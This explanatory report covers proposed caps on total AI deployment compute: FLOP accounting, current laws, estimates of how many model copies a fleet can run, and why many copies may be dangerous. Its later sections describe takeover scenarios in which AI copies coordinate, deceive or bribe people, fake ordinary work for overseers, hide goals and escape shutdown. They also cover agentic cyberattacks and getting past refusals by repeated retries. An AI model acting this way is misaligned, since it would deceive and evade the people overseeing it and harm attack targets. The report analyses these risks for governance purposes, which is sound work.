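# Limits on the total computing power that AI developers and countries may use to run models

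## What is a budget for deployment compute?

A deployment-compute budget is a cap on the total computing power that one AI developer, or one country, may use to run AI models over some period, such as a year. After a model is built, customers may run it to answer questions or write software, and its developer may run it to do AI research. A budget would aim to limit how many copies of a model can work at once and how much they get done in total. Most regulation of AI and computing power concerns building models rather than running them, and none of the main AI laws now in force includes a deployment-compute budget.

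### Counting compute

Engineers measure compute, short for computing power, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that they are written in powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Many documents write "FLOPs" for both, so it is worth checking which one a proposed limit counts.

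Getting from speed to amount takes four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in real work. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the compute of a large AI company in late 2025. An H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a yardstick, has a top speed of about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, which uses coarsely rounded numbers, and about half that at the finer 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, 200,000 H100s therefore have a combined top speed of 4×10²⁰ FLOP/s, and at 40 per cent utilisation they perform about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP in three months.

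Companies use many other chips, and analysts convert these into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The comment equates 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips with those 200,000 H100s, which makes one Trainium 2 about two-thirds of an H100-equivalent. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the world's total in May 2026 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. At the speed and utilisation above, that many chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that recurs in AI law, in under two hours.

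Training compute is the total computing power used to build a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to do things like write code and solve science problems. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it runs. A single request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but the total across all requests to a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

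Each piece of text that a model generates comes from its own copy of the model, and the copies can run in different data centres. A copy here means one running instance working on its own task. Many copies can share a single stored model.

Building a model and running one overlap. The EU AI Act counts generating synthetic data as training compute, although this requires running a model. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on tasks and scoring its attempts. Conversely, when thousands of copies of a model work on the developer's own AI research (a form of internal deployment), they use inference compute to help train a better model next. Whoever drafts a budget has to decide whether each of these uses counts as training or deployment, or developers will choose the classification that suits them.

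### Four kinds of limit

A hypothetical developer running 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit precision could perform 8×10¹⁹ FLOP every second, or about 2.5×10²⁷ in a year.

A training cap limits the compute a developer may use to train one model. If the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, this developer reaches it after about 35 hours. For the other 99.6 per cent of the year, it may run the finished model on every chip it owns or train more models of the same size. The cap limits, at least roughly, how capable one model becomes, but not how many copies of it the developer can run.

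A per-system rate limit caps the compute per second that a single AI system may use while it runs. A limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the top speed of five H100s, prevents any one system from working very fast or trying very many approaches at once, but the developer can still run 8,000 such systems side by side. A rate limit also needs a rule for what counts as one system, because 8,000 systems that exchange messages and pursue one goal closely resemble a single large one.

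A deployment-compute budget limits the total computation that all of a developer's systems may use over a set period. Suppose the developer may use 10²⁶ FLOP a year on inference. If each system runs at the rate limit just described, that is enough to run about 317 systems all year, or roughly 4 per cent of the 8,000 the chips could support. It is also enough to run all 8,000 for two weeks. The accounting period therefore matters a great deal, because a yearly budget permits a short burst of very high activity that a daily budget would prevent.

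Within the total, a developer can run a few copies of a large model or many copies of a small one, and can work on one long problem or a million short ones. The budget does not limit training or how good a model is. It also does not fix the amount of useful work, because software improves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimated that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. That suggests each unit of compute could do more agent work by the end of the year, so a budget fixed in FLOP would have allowed more of it.

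A chip-stock limit caps the amount of hardware a developer or country may hold. A country limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents can run only as much inference as those chips allow, so the limit also caps inference. The country can still choose how to use the chips, and could devote them all to one giant training run or to running copies of a model. The United States came close to such a limit in early 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule on chip exports. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), the rule let most countries import 50,000 advanced chips a year, and more if the buyers met demanding security requirements. Because the rule capped yearly imports rather than total holdings, a country's stock could have kept growing. The Trump administration later dropped the rule.

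### What existing laws count

The compute thresholds in AI law so far trigger duties for developers who cross them, rather than capping compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its provider to evaluate and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

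In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares these two instruments with the UK's non-statutory code of practice, which uses similar benchmarks, and lists all three as "silent" on inference. The American order also had a second trigger, for data centres with a capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second (Caputo gives the figure in FLOPs, but a capacity is a speed), equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. This trigger comes closer to covering deployment than a training threshold does, since the same chips can often both train and run models, but it too only required reporting and did not limit use.

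California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and is not in Ansari's comparison, follows the same pattern. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines covered models as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not count inference. The law also requires developers to file summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but this requirement does not specify an amount of compute.

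*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that high training thresholds are common in American bills. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. If legislators adopt them, the state could restrict some internal deployment based on its purpose, though not necessarily its total compute.

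Ansari objects to this omission mainly because of inference scaling, which means getting better answers from a model by using more compute on each task. The model may produce many attempts and keep the best, or reason at greater length before it answers. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ FLOP in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, but a developer can use inference scaling to stay under a training threshold with little loss of capability.

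That concern is about how capable one system can become. The number of copies is a separate gap, which would remain even if regulators could count the compute behind every answer. A deployment-compute budget affects both, because longer reasoning and additional copies draw on the same total. But it limits only that total, so a developer under a tight budget might well run fewer copies and let each one reason for longer.

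### Training thresholds under strain

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. McCandlish wrote in the original post on X that this holds for models "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

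According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is roughly the quantity counted under SB 53. McCandlish's claim covered only most of Anthropic's new models, and in the same discussion the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Anthropic had earlier seemed likely to pass 10²⁶ FLOP quickly. In a note that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in 2025, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, reported hearing from Anthropic that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future ones would be much bigger. Well over a year later, most of the company's new models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

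McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, which fits earlier research. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. If that pace had held since Biden's October 2023 order, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP then would need about 5×10²⁴ now, half the European threshold.

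Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish adds that regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs and consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. A lower threshold would bring more models under the rules but would not change the number of copies being run. The voluntary limits that Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have been discussing would not change it either. Those limits are based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text.

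### Do numbers matter if each copy is safe?

Suppose regulators find a mix of thresholds and tests that ensures a single copy of any model poses little danger. Would it still matter how many copies run?

Whether a deployment-compute budget adds much safety beyond a limit on each model depends on where the danger comes from. Some harms may require a feat that no weak system can perform, however often it tries. A limit on each model can prevent those harms, and a deployment-compute budget adds a burden but little safety. Other harms may grow with the total amount of work done, such as the number of computer networks probed for a weakness or the number of experiments run to develop a more powerful model. A cap on each model doesn't limit that total. Copies may also be able to do together what none of them could do alone, in which case testing one copy is a poor guide to what a thousand can do.

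In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that the self-styled "Swarm" behind a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, consisted of about a thousand agents, and that companies which automate their AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger. According to IT之家, McCandlish cites the attack as a reason to lower the 10²⁶ threshold, because rules that relied on that threshold alone did not cover it. Someone who favours a budget would point to the number of agents instead. But a thousand is few for a company that serves millions of customers, so any budget large enough for ordinary business would have allowed them. Several hundred thousand agents on one project would be much harder to fit within such a budget.

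## How many copies of a model can a given amount of compute run?

The number of copies that can run is the available compute divided by the compute that one copy uses. Both numbers are uncertain, and one set of estimates for 2030 ranges from under 8,000 copies to about 6 billion. The compute used to train the model is a useful starting point, because a developer can run the model on the same chips once training ends.

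### From training compute to copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

Generating one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N FLOP. Training takes more. For each token of training text, the chips first run the model forwards, which costs the same 2N, and then work backwards through it to find how each parameter should change, which costs about 4N. That comes to 6N per token and 6ND for the whole text. The number of tokens that the training compute could generate is therefore

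6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

or about three times the number of tokens in the training text. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs more to run but also cost more to train, by the same factor.

If the training text has 30 trillion tokens, the training compute could generate 90 trillion tokens. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second without a break produces about 316 million tokens a year, so the same compute could run about 285,000 copies for a year. Ten tokens a second is 450 words a minute, a little faster than the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses as the speed of human thought.

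Those 285,000 copies use up a fixed amount of compute, but the chips can keep running afterwards. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips at the same utilisation could generate another 90 trillion tokens every 100 days, enough for just over a million copies for as long as the chips last. The researcher Tom Davidson made an early estimate this way. According to *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that reviews such estimates, Davidson assumed that training GPT-4 took 3×10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days and concluded that the same chips could run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. Davidson's assumptions imply about 10 trillion tokens of training text, for which the 3D rule gives the same number of copies.

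Under a deployment-compute budget, the size of the model matters again. A developer that may use 10²⁶ FLOP a year can run about 1.6 million copies of a model with 100 billion parameters at 10 tokens a second, but only 160,000 copies of a model with a trillion. (The 317 rate-limited systems that the same budget allowed in the earlier example were much bigger users. Each ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, as much as 5,000 copies of the smaller model.)

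### Simplifications

Many large models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. In both formulas, N should then be the number of parameters used per token, and the 3D rule still holds. Using the total instead can greatly understate the number of copies. *Counting AGIs* finds that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run 51,800 copies if each token used all of its reported 1.76 trillion parameters, and 518,000 if each token used a tenth of them. A sparse model saves less memory than compute, because the chips have to store the unused parameters too.

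The 2N figure also leaves out the computation that relates each new token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text. This omission matters more now than when people first made these estimates, because *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, many-step agent work now dominates commercial inference. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents mostly reread text they have already seen, and that they account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Operators store intermediate results from the earlier text to avoid repeating calculations, which saves compute but takes up memory.

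Memory is often the tighter limit. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Operators get round this by serving many copies in a batch, so that one fetch produces a token for each copy. Epoch AI still assumes a utilisation of only 5 to 30 per cent for inference, compared with the 40 per cent used in the examples so far. At 10 per cent, the training chips would run 250,000 copies instead of a million. Figures in H100-equivalents don't reflect this difference, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the unit by a chip's advertised 8-bit speed alone. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index for inference that also takes account of memory and communication between chips.

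A model's reasoning tokens take as much compute to generate as any others. If nine in ten tokens are reasoning, a copy that writes 10 tokens a second produces one token of finished work a second.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the count. The 6ND formula covers only training on a fixed text, so reinforcement learning adds to the training compute without adding to D. xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4 (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). The total compute used to train such a model could generate about 6D tokens.

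### Counting from the chips

One can estimate the number of copies from the number of chips, without assuming anything about training. For example, a developer might have one million H100-equivalents, about three-fifths of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The best public figure for throughput comes from Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers, published in October 2025. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models and that each GPT-5 token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus 25% for other software that calls the model, comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

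That is about 460 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent. A million H100-equivalents would generate 460 million tokens a second, enough for 46 million copies at 10 tokens a second each. The low and high ends of the compute-based range give 24 million and 240 million copies. *Counting AGIs* cites a separate estimate of 256 tokens a second for GPT-4 on an H100, which would give 26 million copies.

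The figure of 46 million is about 160 times the 285,000 derived from training compute because the fleet is much larger relative to the model. In a year, the fleet could generate as many tokens as the compute from 160 such training runs could. But a developer would not normally use its whole fleet to run copies. Epoch AI estimates that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to inference, and the same share of a million chips would run about 20 million copies.

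Agents that do long tasks need more hardware each. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips can be made from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production. It then multiplies that estimate by the number of agents each chip can serve, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the result is that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on the best models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model.

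Scaling this down to a million H100-equivalents takes some guesswork. The world had around 20 million in May 2026, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, there will be roughly 140 million by the end of 2027. A million of them would then run between 240,000 and 1.2 million agents on the best models, or about 14 million on DeepSeek's.

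So the same fleet might run 46 million copies or fewer than one million. Much of the gap probably comes from agents keeping long histories in memory, and from models being larger than GPT-5 or running faster than 10 tokens a second. A regulator worried about agents should probably use the lower range.

### More copies or faster copies

A developer can also use the same chips to run fewer, faster copies. If the fleet's total stays at 460 million tokens a second, the fleet can run 46 million copies at 10 tokens a second each, 4.6 million at 100, or 460,000 at 1,000.

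AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of a model. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. At human speed, it would take about 50 million copies to produce the same output.

In practice, speeding up each copy reduces the number of copies more than proportionally. An operator usually has to put fewer copies in a batch, so each fetch from memory yields fewer tokens and the total falls. The scenario assumes mostly specialised inference chips, which can reduce this loss. Fast copies may also spend time waiting for an experiment or slow software to finish.

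A regulatory limit on the number of copies would therefore achieve little without a limit on their speed, whereas a budget in FLOP covers both.

### Why published estimates disagree

Much of the worry about large numbers of copies goes back to Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, which estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI its creator could run. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a rougher figure for a similar system. *Counting AGIs* estimates the size of the first population of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can.

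| Estimate | Compute assumed | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | 10³⁰ FLOP, equal to the training compute | A human-level system using 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a year | About 300 million |
| Amodei | The chips that trained the model, around 2027 | An instance at 10 to 100 times human speed | "Millions" |
| *Counting AGIs*, for 2030 | The chips for a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, or a company's projected fleet | The output of one professional, or one human brain | 7,800 to 6 billion |
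| Epoch AI | OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference in 2025 | The work of one person on tasks AI can do | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye | AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 | One agent session on a top model | Tens to hundreds of millions |

Karnofsky's number is large mainly because he assumes a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, 10,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that appears in AI law. His assumptions come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain to estimate how much compute AI would need. Dividing 10³⁰ FLOP by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. Under the 3D rule, copies that write 10 tokens a second would reach this number only if the model were trained on about 33 quadrillion tokens of text, over 1,000 times the 30 trillion assumed above. This difference in training text accounts for the whole gap between Karnofsky's 300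 million and the 285,000 from the worked example. A developer could reach Karnofsky's ratio with less text, such as by spending most of the training compute on reinforcement learning, but nobody has trained a model on anything like this scale.

Amodei gives no detailed calculation for his figure of "millions" of copies. Each copy works at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the figure is equivalent to at least tens of millions of copies at human speed. The chips in the 100-day example could run only about 100,000 copies at 100 tokens a second, so running millions would take a larger cluster or a model that needs less compute. Either is plausible, given how fast clusters have been growing.

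The range in *Counting AGIs* is more revealing, since its four methods give very different answers for the same year:

- The lowest figure, 7,800, takes the ratio between training compute and the cost of a token from GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. By the 3D rule, that ratio implies only 300 billion tokens of training text. The post calls this its least appealing method, and it is hard to see why a model in 2030 would have so little.
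- The highest, 6.1 billion, starts from OpenAI's estimated output in 2024 and assumes that a token never gets more expensive. Training compute grows about 9,000-fold by 2030, and every bit of the growth goes into extra copies.
- Dividing compute by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one estimate of what the human brain does, gives 22 million.
- The last method starts from about 100 million H100-equivalents and a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-4. It gives 20 million.

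Which of these answers is closest to correct depends largely on whether better models will need more compute per token. The post's two extreme answers rest on opposite assumptions about this, and I would not put much weight on either.

Even with the hardware fixed, the definition of a worker can change the answer several hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 480,000 chips do the work of 80 million people if a person thinks 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens a day. But GPT-5 often needs far more tokens than a person would. On software tasks from the research group METR, it used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which cuts the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Dividing the chips' total computing speed by the brain's estimated speed instead gives only about 100,000 people. Epoch AI's central estimate of 7 million combines the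 first two approaches and has the advantage of being based on a model that people were actually using.

### Inference scaling and the number of copies

All these counts depend on how much compute a copy needs to do its task well. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains in his February 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if developers improve their models by using 100 times as much inference compute per task, the chips that trained a new model can work on only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. The million-chip fleet would then run 460,000 copies instead of 46 million. Ord adds that this is equivalent to running the same number of copies 100 times slower. Either way, the copies do 1 per cent as much human-equivalent work per day, so a new model has less effect on the world when it first appears.

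Ord's revised version, which the research organisation GovAI published as a technical report in October 2025, specifies that the 1 per cent is relative to an equally powerful model that got its abilities from pretraining and runs on the same number of chips. But that model would probably be larger, and so would need more compute per token. By the rule of thumb in Ord's original essay, using 100 times the inference compute improves a model about as much as using 25 times the pretraining compute. If a developer splits the extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more text, the model becomes about five times as large. The inference-scaled model could then handle about 5 per cent as many tasks as the larger one, which is still a steep drop.

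The GovAI report also says that the gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, which limits how much compute developers would want to use on each task. Developers can also save the extra compute for hard problems. If one task in 100 gets 1,000 times the usual compute and the rest get the usual amount, the average compute per task rises 11-fold and the number of tasks that can run at once falls to about 9 per cent of its previous level.

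Someone who steals a model to get help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few very good answers, so a shortage of copies would hardly hold them back. Inference scaling could make this danger worse, because it would let more models give answers that good.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, applies a similar argument to Karnofsky's scenario. OpenAI's o3 model could cost about $3,000 to run on a single puzzle at its highest setting. The post argues that if the first AGIs are that expensive, their creator could not run hundreds of millions of them.

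However, the post also estimates that inference costs fall about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's more recent estimate for a given level of performance is 13-fold. At either rate, a 100-fold increase in cost would disappear within about two years. A developer with a fixed FLOP budget would benefit less, because some of the fall comes from cheaper chips rather than from models that need less compute. Demand may also absorb the new capacity. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

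In a comment under the forum post, Gwern describes how a developer could speed up the recovery. It can run a compute-intensive model on many problems, keep the successful answers, and train the next model to reach them directly. The new model then needs far less compute to do what the old one could do only after a long search. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much this way, by training repeatedly on the results of its own searches. A developer doing this might not release the compute-intensive model.

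Ord's argument therefore holds best for the first months after a new level of ability appears. Another commenter points out that even then, a leading lab could run many very fast copies by switching its compute from development to inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI uses 44 per cent of its chips for inference. Without adding chips, a developer with that share could more than double its number of copies by making the switch.

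## Why might many copies be dangerous if each one is limited?

If a training cap kept every AI model at or below the level of a good human professional, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could still run between a few hundred thousand and tens of millions of copies. The copies might outnumber the people who want to stop them, do enough AI research to make the cap useless, or attack computer systems on a large scale. They could also let a small group take power without much help from anyone else, and a single fault in the model could affect every copy at once. Each danger depends on its own assumptions, and a limit on total compute would reduce some much more than others.

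### Outnumbering people

Many accounts of an AI takeover involve a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. In his Cold Takes essay, the source of the 300 million copies in the table above, Holden Karnofsky instead imagines AIs that can do whatever a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that these AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity.

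Several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money by trading or developing new technology, use it to rent more hardware, and work out how to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions. With that much labour, the AIs could design weapons, build robots or break into enough computer systems to disable everyone else's equipment. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

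Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe to run before people turned off their servers. The AIs could bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them. They could also hack the company that runs them, so that its staff see ordinary work on their screens while the copies do something else. This is speculative, as Karnofsky says, but every step needs only skills that some humans already have. A cap that holds models at the level of a human professional would therefore not rule it out.

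The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a more ambitious version of this idea *collective superintelligence*. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki defines the term as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current systems include large companies and whole fields of science, so the standard is high. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, such a collective does best on tasks that can be split into parts, and becomes more capable by adding members or organising them better. Digital minds would have some advantages over a human organisation, because their owner can duplicate them at will, some designs might let them share memories, and duplicates could have closely matching goals. Karnofsky's AIs would only need to be stronger than the people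 resisting them, which is a lower standard than Bostrom's definition.

Both ideas depend heavily on the copies working together. Karnofsky mostly assumes they would, noting only that AIs would have plenty of ways to communicate, such as opening their own email accounts. But two copies of one model may work for rival companies, with different instructions and information, so they may not cooperate even though they have the same parameters.

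There are also reasons to expect some coordination. If training leaves a model with an unwanted goal, every copy starts out with it. Each copy can also predict fairly well what the others will do, because they all reason the same way. The Hugging Face attack, carried out by agents that called themselves the Swarm, is some evidence that agents can act as a group. However, a thousand agents working on one operation is very different from millions of copies abandoning their separate employers.

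Karnofsky's answer to another objection has the same weakness. The objection is that if many companies and governments have their own AIs, those AIs might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this fails if the AIs all side with one another against people, because then only the total resources on each side matter. The reply works only if AIs from different developers would side with one another. If they wouldn't, the balance of power is a strong protection, at least against this kind of takeover.

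Many copies might also cause trouble with little warning. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but points out that revolutions often start suddenly, because people who want to rebel wait until they have a real chance of winning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group that wrote AI 2027, adds in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that capable agents with the wrong goals might hide them until they no longer have to. If they did, years of good behaviour by millions of copies would be weak evidence of safety.

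### Research that defeats the cap

Better algorithms weaken a training cap over time. At the pace mentioned earlier, they have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 in a year. If large numbers of AI systems did the research and made progress four times as fast, the effect would be like multiplying the budget by 40 in a year. A developer under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could then train a model that would have taken 4×10²⁶ FLOP a year before.

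The copies would only have to be numerous, cheap, and good enough to do a useful part of the work, even if none were better than a human researcher. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

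More detailed figures followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Results varied a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than one might infer from these figures, because it has many other bottlenecks.

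The strongest objection to this route is one of those bottlenecks, the large amount of compute that AI researchers need to test ideas by running experiments. A million more copies can suggest a million more ideas, but testing them still requires enough chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is well above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully. If σ is close to 0, research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra thinkers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for leading AI companies in two ways. In its baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, but in an alternative model that allows for the growing size of experiments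 at the frontier, σ is about 0. Neither estimate is conclusive, because the data on research compute and wages are limited.

Human labour could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology helps in two ways: it increases the research that each unit of compute can do, and it reduces the share of tasks that need a person. The tasks complement each other, which means that doing more of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another. If a cap on each model kept some essential tasks out of AI's reach, human researchers would go on limiting the pace however many copies the company ran. (The model leaves out experiments, so it doesn't help to decide between the two estimates of σ.)

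This is a reason to think caps on capability work better than they first appear to. But it only holds if the cap is low enough to leave important research tasks to people, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the share left to people is shrinking. People who worry about this route can also reply that researchers test many ideas on small models first, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Even a modest speed-up in research would weaken a cap that legislators seldom revise.

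### Attacks in bulk

The most direct evidence that the number of copies matters comes from cybersecurity. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The post concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that connect an AI model to hacking tools and let it use them by itself. Developers built them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked as a test, but criminals have used them against real targets.

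According to the NCSC findings reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the most prominent framework for AI-driven attacks is Artex. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October. Such frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. The NCSC found that they exploit only familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly every attack the agency has seen.

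The models that attackers use are often ordinary. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Some of these groups use older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a common type of flaw in the organisation's database software.

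Loui adds that if a model refuses to help, the attacker can start a new session and try again. Repetition can therefore defeat a safeguard that looks good in a single test. If a model refuses 99 in 100 harmful requests, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The agents did what competent hackers could already do, but more often and for less money, which is roughly what one would expect if their number alone could cause harm. The NCSC predicted in an earlier assessment that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

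The threat also depends on how capable each system is. On 1 December, a week after reporting the rise, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built. Limiting the number of copies would not undo this gain in what a single system can do.

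Defenders can run copies too. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses for them: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. Over the summer of 2026, software makers issued security fixes at record rates.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that defenders can yet use AI as freely as attackers do. Martin (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack either works or it doesn't, and automated systems do well when success is that clear. Defence often has no such clear measure of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's mistake, such as a fix that cuts staff off from the company network, can do as much damage as the attack it was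 meant to stop. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive step, so a thousand defending copies may have to wait for approval while a thousand attacking copies all act at once.

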